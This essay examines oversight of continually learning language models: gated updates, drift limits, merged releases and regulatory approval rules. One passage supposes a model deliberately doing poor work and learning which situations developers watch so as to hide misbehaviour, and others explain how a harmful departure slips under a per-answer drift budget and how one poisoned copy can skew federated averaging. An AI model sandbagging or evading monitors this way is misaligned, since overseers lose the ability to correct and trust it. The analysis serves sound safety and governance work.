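Cursor lets all of Composer's weights change but deploys a new checkpoint only if it passes a set of tests. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, apply a similar check to the self-edits that SEAL produces. Before adding an update to the model, a program measures *f*, the damage it would do to earlier knowledge, and compares this with a budget ε. If *f* is no larger than ε, the program accepts the update. Otherwise it looks for the largest fraction α that satisfies

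*f*(α × update) ≤ ε

and adds the update at that reduced strength. If even the smallest permitted fraction does too much damage, the program rejects the update.

They tried three measures of damage on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The first was the fall in accuracy on facts the model had learned earlier, limited to 7%. The second was the loss of confidence in its own answers, limited to 0.08 bits per token, so the model had to stay about 95% as confident (2^−0.08 ≈ 0.95). The third was KL divergence, limited to 0.7 bits per token. In sequences of eight updates, the accuracy check gave the best results, although the model's outputs shifted by a similar amount under all three. The shift grew with each update, even though every update had passed a check.

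Small losses can build up in this way even when no single update looks bad. Researchers who test new drugs call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. One rule accepted a proposed version if it was better than the version in use on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

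The simulated manufacturer proposed versions that were each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Every version was acceptable under this rule, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 accepted updates would lower both by 12.5 points. In the simulations, software approved under this rule consistently deteriorated.

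Comparing every new version with the original prevents this slide, but software that has improved can still fall back to about its original level. In simulations where versions alternately got better and worse, this rule performed about as badly as approving every version. Feng and colleagues designed stricter rules that compare a new version with every version approved so far. These rules controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes.

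The rules also limit how many mistakes accumulate. Suppose Composer produces 1,750 checkpoints in a year and a tenth of them are bad. A test that wrongly passes 5% of bad versions would let through about nine. Feng and colleagues' rules avoid this by dividing a fixed allowance for errors among the tests in a given period. They also use newly collected data, so a manufacturer cannot tune its software to questions it has already seen. But these guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. An assistant that gains new kinds of users, or whose users change how they work, does not meet this condition.

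A quick test may also be too small to detect the losses it is meant to prevent. If a model's refusal rate drops from 90% to 89%, a tester needs nearly 15,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. A test with 200 prompts can catch a collapse but will usually miss a one-point drop. Ten such drops would lower the rate to 80%.

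### Limits on drift

Barez suggests requiring a learning model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, with automatic retesting if it moves too far. After each update, a program could run the instance and the reference checkpoint on the same prompts and calculate the KL divergence between their output distributions. If the divergence exceeded the limit, the program would freeze the instance. Testers would then examine it fully and either approve it or restore an earlier version.

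This limit applies to the distance from the reference checkpoint, not from the previous version, so many small steps in the same direction will eventually trigger it. In the toy model of drift, an instance takes 10,000 updates to move 100 units if the updates are purely random, but only about 1,810 if each update also has a common part of 0.05. A limit of 100 units would trigger retesting much sooner for instances under steady pressure, which most need it.

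The protection weakens if testers make each approved instance the new reference. Change is then measured from zero again, so the model can drift further from the original after each full test. Testers can limit this drift by also comparing each version with earlier references, as Feng and colleagues' rules do.

A limit on distance may still miss a dangerous change, since a small movement in the weights or outputs can greatly alter behaviour. It can also require more retests than anyone could do. If a million separately updated instances each reach their limit every 90 days, testers will have to examine about 11,000 a day. Most operators would probably freeze or reset those instances instead, so the limit would in practice cap how much each customer's assistant could learn.

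An operator can also limit departures from the reference checkpoint within each answer. As the learning instance writes, a program adds up how far its token probabilities differ from the checkpoint's. Once the total passes a set limit, the checkpoint writes the rest. Training under this rule would encourage the instance to depart from the checkpoint only where its new knowledge matters most. But a harmful departure can be very short. If the checkpoint gives a 2% chance to the word that begins a dangerous answer, an instance that always chooses this word adds only log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, to the total. A limit of 20 bits would allow three such choices in a single answer.

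### Shared releases that merge what instances learn

If many copies learn separately, a developer can combine what they have learned into a single new model, test it and give it to everyone. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging, for training models on phones. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data and sends back the changed model, but not the data. The server then takes an average, giving more influence to copies that learned from more examples:

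θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ

Here θₖ is the set of weights from copy *k*, nₖ is the number of examples it learned from, and *n* is the total.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.0 in both the hospital's copy and the law firm's. After 300 examples the hospital's has risen to 1.6, and after 100 examples the law firm's has fallen to 0.8. The new value is

(300/400) × 1.6 + (100/400) × 0.8 = 1.4

and both copies start the next round from there.

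Averaging can fail badly when the copies didn't start from the same weights. In the two-weight model, weights of −1 and −1 return the input unchanged, just as weights of 1 and 1 do. The average of these two models has weights of 0 and 0 and returns 0 for every input. Larger networks also have many different arrangements of weights that produce the same outputs. A neuron that detects cats in one network may be in the same position as a neuron that detects dogs in another, and averaging them spoils both.

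McMahan and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, each from a different set of 600 examples. When the networks had started from different random weights, averaging their weights produced a network that performed much worse than either. When they had started from the same weights, the averaged network did better than both on the full training set. In *Coordination-free Decentralised Federated Learning on Complex Networks* (2023), 100 networks with different starting weights reached almost the same accuracy on their own, then lost nearly all they had learned at the first averaging and recovered only by training further.

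Instances of a released model are easier to average because they all start from the reference checkpoint, but they can still move too far apart. *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (2018) explains that averaging fails when the distance between models is large compared with the region around a good solution in which the loss behaves simply. Long periods of separate learning can produce such distances, so merging every week is more likely to succeed than merging every year.

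Merging has had mixed results with large language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six merging methods on four open-weight models, using 12 fine-tuned versions of each. The versions had learned different and sometimes conflicting things, as the hospital's and law firm's instances would. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the original model. It adds up each version's changes to the original model, scales the total and applies it to the original. The other five methods mostly brought no notable improvement.

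Even a successful merge may lose useful knowledge and keep bad habits. In the toy model of drift, each instance moved 100 units through private experience and 500 through a pressure common to all users. If a developer averages 10,000 such instances, the common part stays at 500 units, but the private part shrinks to about 1 because the random directions largely cancel. The merged model would lose almost all the knowledge that only one hospital needs, so the hospital would have to keep that knowledge in notes or an adapter. If all users encouraged flattery, the merged model would still flatter as much as the separate instances did.

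Merging also protects privacy less than it may seem to. McMahan and colleagues note that in some simple language models, the update from a phone reveals exactly which words its owner typed. Averaging updates without checking them also allows sabotage. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, an attacker who controls one can shift the average by any amount by sending back a change 1,000 times as large as the shift they want. The developer can prevent this particular attack by capping the size of each copy's change.

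Merging alone does not keep instances identical, because those that go on learning while they serve customers diverge again as soon as they receive the new release. To avoid this, the operator can have the approved version answer all users while background copies learn from the conversations, and release the merged result only after a full test. Customers then always use identical, tested weights, but they have to wait for the next release to benefit from what the background copies learn.

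### The delay before a tested release

Suppose full testing takes three weeks and a developer freezes a candidate every Monday. The candidate frozen on 1 June goes into use on 22 June, when its weights are three weeks old, and is replaced on 29 June, when they are four weeks old. Three candidates are under test at any time. If the developer froze one every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, about 100 would be under test at once.

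A failed test makes the delay longer. Suppose testers discover on 22 June that the candidate from 1 June has become dishonest. The candidates from 8 and 15 June came from the same line of training, so they probably have the fault too. If engineers need a week to repair it, they can freeze a sound candidate on 29 June and release it on 20 July. Until then, customers keep using the candidate frozen on 25 May, which will be eight weeks old by the time it is replaced. The developer can still correct urgent mistakes through the system prompt or stored notes, although these changes also need tests.

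The delay also affects training. Users react to the approved version, which may be a month behind the copy that learns from their reactions. Cursor updates Composer frequently, partly to avoid such a gap. Jackson and colleagues warn that the gap makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer with a three-week test would need either a training method that tolerates old data or a small group of consenting users to try the candidate versions early.

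Some AI safety researchers see reasons to train a model on its live work immediately. If the model deliberately did poor work, regular correction should at least keep its average performance acceptable. But users would then always have a version that nobody had fully audited, and the training could hide the problem instead of removing it, because a model that is corrected only when developers catch it may learn which situations they watch. Developers would also lose an early sign that something was wrong with the model's aims. Probes trained on examples of past misbehaviour might stop working as the misbehaviour changed. If the developers were poor judges of good research, their corrections could also make the model worse at it.

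As a compromise, the developer can update the model every two weeks instead of every hour and audit each version before release. This works only if testers can finish in two weeks or accept a smaller set of tests. The developer can also run the learning model alongside a frozen one to see whether the learning helps. Running both on all work would double the cost, but a small sample may be enough. If the frozen model does nearly as well, the developer has little reason to accept the risks of faster updates.

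### How much learning the safer designs give up

All five designs restrict what an instance can learn or how soon users benefit, and researchers disagree about how serious these limits would be. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts from 2026, Subramani, Arike and colleagues distinguish bounded updates, which cannot take an agent arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint, from unbounded ones. They argue that bounded updates that people can read may be enough for most jobs. But they allow that the hardest work, such as research in mathematics or on cancer, could require open-ended changes to the weights, partly because language models seem to cope badly with large amounts of new, interrelated material in their context.

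Byrnes makes a stronger version of this argument. He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, although he says nobody has tried the experiment.

Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. A student has to understand matrix multiplication before she can understand eigenvectors. Her brain changes as she studies, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the tenth. A frozen model processes each new token through a fixed number of layers, and each time it has to work out the textbook from the beginning. It can write itself notes, but Byrnes says these only make the textbook longer, and the model wouldn't understand them either. He compares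 this to giving a 15-year-old notes in place of the 20 years of experience that would make her an expert.

One commenter disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that when a model writes down a conclusion, its first layers can use it while processing the next token, so a chain of reasoning can be much longer than the number of layers. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that work especially well for it, and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. The commenter accepted that this might be very inefficient, but said automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Another commenter found Byrnes's argument convincing and thought that compressing years of human learning into a few layers would fail in practice.

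A third objection was that models can now do tasks that take a human expert eight hours, though ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule this out. Byrnes replied that such tasks don't require a model to learn anything, because it has already seen billions of lines of code and only has to combine familiar ideas in new ways.

If Byrnes is right about that, frozen models could still do a great deal of ordinary work. A hospital's filing system or a company's billing rules may be new to a model, but the ideas behind them are not. The same seems true of the business with an unusual mix of needs in his earlier example, since the training text covers zoning laws, brakes and hurricanes. HunterJay makes a similar point about company work and expects deeper improvements in ability to come with each new release. On this view, most customers would lose little if their assistants learned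 only through notes, perhaps with a small adapter.

These schemes would mainly hinder long research projects that develop new concepts. A laboratory could run a few open-ended learners for these projects and watch each one closely, which would be impossible with a million. Subramani and colleagues think that companies may keep such agents mostly in-house, offer access to a few trusted partners, and release tested snapshots to everyone else. These learners would still be risky because they would be highly capable and very different from any model tested at release.

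Competition could upset this arrangement. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* warns that frequent audits may be too expensive and that agents which learn only through text might lose out to other agents. If a developer released an open-weight model that learned without limits and did ordinary jobs much better, companies with more cautious designs would be under pressure to follow. The evidence so far does not show whether unrestricted learning would give a model that large an advantage.

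### The designs compared

An operator can combine these designs, for example by keeping each customer's knowledge in notes and improving the shared model through periodic releases. The table compares the designs separately. It assumes that the operator saves the necessary checkpoints and that, for merged releases, only background copies learn between releases.

| Design | Tests before release | Audits | Rollback |
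|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen weights with readable memory** | Results hold for the weights, but testers must also try long memories | Findings about the weights apply to every instance; auditors must read each instance's notes | Engineers restore or delete the notes; the weights need no repair |
| **Frozen model with separate adapters** | Results hold for the model without its adapter; each combination needs its own tests | Findings about the shared weights are a starting point; auditors must examine each adapter | Removing the adapter restores the reference checkpoint exactly but loses what the adapter learned |
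| **Updates accepted after a quick test** | Full results go out of date; later checks cover only what the quick test measures | With shared updating, one audit covers one version; with separate updating, each instance may differ | Engineers restore an earlier accepted version, which may already contain a milder form of the fault |
| **Limits on drift that trigger retesting** | Results probably hold for small changes, without a guarantee | Instances can differ within the limit, so auditors have to sample them | The reference checkpoint is a known restore point, but returning to it loses later learning |
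| **Periodic merged releases** | Each release gets a full test, which delays new learning by weeks | One copy represents all the others until the next release | One earlier release can replace the faulty one everywhere |

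## Approval rules for products that change after release

A developer may need a regulator's permission to release a model that keeps learning, and permission normally covers a particular product. A workable rule therefore has to say which changes make the model a new product that needs new approval. If every changed weight counted, a model like Composer would need approval every five hours, but if no change counted, an approved model could change almost without limit.

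Medical regulators already face this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward. Makers generally have to apply again to make a significant change. This approach suits hip implants better than software. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European rules, notes that the cost of repeated approvals often leads makers to sell a static model, even though its accuracy gradually declines as patients and clinical practice change.

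### Approving changes in advance

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers get future changes approved together with the device, and Congress made this law in 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan and, if the FDA authorises it, can make the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the current edition, issued in August 2025, lists the same three.

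- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy or accepting images from additional scanners. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the result, with the pass marks fixed in advance. If a new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and doesn't release that change.
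- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can go to court or have it seized.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device, which guards against bio-creep. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of an intensive-care alarm wants to reduce false alarms. The plan lets the maker retrain the model as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's, however many updates there are.

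A similar rule applies to competitors. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the competitor must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, which remains the legal reference.

FDA gives rollback much less attention. In an appendix of questions for makers to consider, it asks whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable".

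### Automatic updates and updates for one site

The guidance covers automatic updates made without human review and updates that differ from one hospital or patient to another, so a plan could in principle permit separate updating. The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit what these updates can change and discuss them with its staff early. For local updates, the plan should explain which local conditions justify a different version and how often updates will happen, such as once a year or continuously.

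Another of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters into the machine. When the FDA authorised the device, the maker had too little data on patients with a particular condition. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the model for these patients and tune it to individual sites. The aim is to keep the variability of two settings, air volume per breath and per minute, within a stated percentage.

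In the FDA's first scenario, the maker collects the new data, retrains the model and checks its recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, as the protocol requires. It can then update the labelling and install the new version only at the sites concerned, without having to apply again.

In the other scenario, the maker retrains the model for the same purpose but can't use the protocol's reference standard, the agreed way of establishing the right answer. Because it uses a different one, it has to apply again, even though the plan included the retraining. The new version may be just as good, but the FDA never agreed to the standard used to test it.

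When the FDA authorises a plan, it approves a procedure as well as a product. A hospital's copy can have different weights from the one the FDA reviewed, but the maker must be able to show that it produced those weights by following the approved steps. A lineage record would be the natural evidence for this.

Few makers have used this option. Of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, researchers found that 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). One device with a plan is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated device had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for subgroups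 of patients.

Fibresolve's model stays fixed between updates. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the market were "locked" in this way. Experience so far therefore supports advance approval of occasional, supervised retraining, but offers little evidence about devices that learn continuously.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the changes were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment"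 and described in the technical documentation (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*).

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The change must be one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and it must either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. An unplanned change that does neither needs no new assessment. But the provider has to find out whether the change has affected compliance, and if a million instances have learned separately, it can do so only by sampling them.

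To obtain the exemption, a provider must have determined the changes beforehand, and the conformity assessment must have covered them, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes has to be. One provider might set out the data, the pass marks and the limits on each update, while another might write that its system "will improve by learning from feedback", which would cover nearly any change.

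The difference matters more in Europe because an outsider may not review the plan before release. FDA staff read a device maker's plan, but under *Article 43*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu with the 2026 amendments, providers in seven of the eight listed high-risk areas assess their own systems. A company that sells hiring software could therefore write a vague plan and approve it itself, although the authorities could still challenge it later.

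Article 15(4), which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers of learning systems to do what they can to prevent "feedback loops", in which a system's biased outputs shape its later input. Suppose hiring software slightly favours graduates of one university. The employer hires more of them, so they make up most of the successful employees in the software's next round of training data, and the preference grows. The data doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done. The Act also relies on monitoring after release, which a recital describes as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

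These rules do not yet apply. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody will know how broad a description of future learning the authorities will accept.

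### State laws on frontier models

American state laws on the most powerful models mainly require disclosure rather than approval, but they too need a rule for when a changed model triggers their requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

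This lets each developer set its own threshold, though it does so publicly. A developer that updated its model every five hours might truthfully say that no single update was substantial, even if a month of updates had changed the model a great deal. Comparing each version with the one described in the last report would be safer, just as the FDA compares a changed device with the original.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, include duties that don't depend on how a developer classifies an update. In New York, large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An incident or a date is much easier to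 recognise than a substantial modification, but a model like Composer would change more than a thousand times between annual audits.

Computing power is also a poor guide to which learning models need attention. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a Lawfare analysis, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that measures taken at the time of training become less reliable if a model can gain abilities in use. California's law partly allows for this, because it counts the computing a developer spends on later training. But harmful changes can take very little computing. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, at roughly six operations per weight per token. That is less than a hundred-millionth of California's threshold, yet fine-tuning on a similar scale can seriously weaken a model's refusals.

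### Responsibility for what users teach a model

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, also asks who should be liable when a model learns something harmful. He imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent who uses it for some time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

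The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have foreseen or detected it. The developer knows most about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns. The software company chose to sell the model to an industry with its own risks and rules. Wilf-Townsend observes that AI companies currently have both the expertise and the control, which makes them the obvious target for regulation. Continual learning would move some of the control to users without giving them the expertise. It would also weaken laws that regulate a company's general practices instead of its models, since important changes could happen after the company finishes its work.

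He thinks a user who deliberately makes a model break the law should bear some responsibility. Accidental changes are harder to deal with. Regulators could inspect individual instances, though continuous monitoring would intrude on users' privacy, or they could regulate how developers allow their models to change. The second option fits the insurance case better, because the developer and the software company can limit and test what the model learns, while the agent can do neither. An approved change plan would be one way to regulate these changes.

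### An advance plan for a general-purpose model

The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, with an impact assessment that considers how they affect one another. The number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from three for three changes to 4,950 for 100. A ventilator company can say in advance what its software might get better at, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that makers of innovative medical AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. This must be even harder for makers of a general-purpose model, which might learn zoning law in one office and chemistry in another.

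A list of intended changes also leaves out the unintended ones. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, the results included praise for Nazi ideology, which a plan to teach a model programming would not have mentioned. Device law's way of handling surprises relies on the device having a fixed use. In another version of the FDA's alarm example, the retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, and the maker must apply again before marketing the device for this. But people can use a general-purpose model for a cyberattack as soon as it can help with one, without waiting for a new label.

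These objections are strong against a plan that tries to list everything the model might learn, but a plan could instead specify how the model learns and what must stay the same. For example, a developer could commit to changing only an adapter, training only on certain data, and keeping the model within a set distance of the reference checkpoint. The plan could also name the tests of honesty and refusal that every version must pass, and require learning to stop if a version fails. The FDA's suggested boundaries for automatic updates are a step toward such a plan. Before a frozen general-purpose model is released, nobody lists everything it can do either. Testers look for the most dangerous abilities and sample the rest.

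The sandbox tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could provide evidence for such a plan. Evaluators would estimate how often ordinary use leads to dangerous behaviour, how easily an attacker could push a well-behaved instance into it, and how far a model's abilities could grow. A regulator could then judge the learning process as well as the initial model.

A plan of this kind seems workable for shared updating, because the developer can test each version against the original before anyone uses it. It could also work for separately updated instances that each do one job, such as scheduling a hospital's operations, because testers would know what each instance was for. For a million instances that can learn anything, the developer could still write a plan, but it would contain little more than a promise to keep monitoring them. Even in medicine, the Congressional Research Service found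 no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026.

The same report mentions the more radical idea of regulating generative AI in medicine more like a health care provider than a device. A doctor keeps her licence as she learns. The authorities examine her at the start, require her to keep up her training and can discipline her if she harms a patient. This way, regulators wouldn't have to decide when an AI had become a new product. But the authorities license each doctor individually. If regulators examined one instance of an AI and licensed a million, they would be assuming that the others were like it, which is no longer safe once each has learned from different patients.
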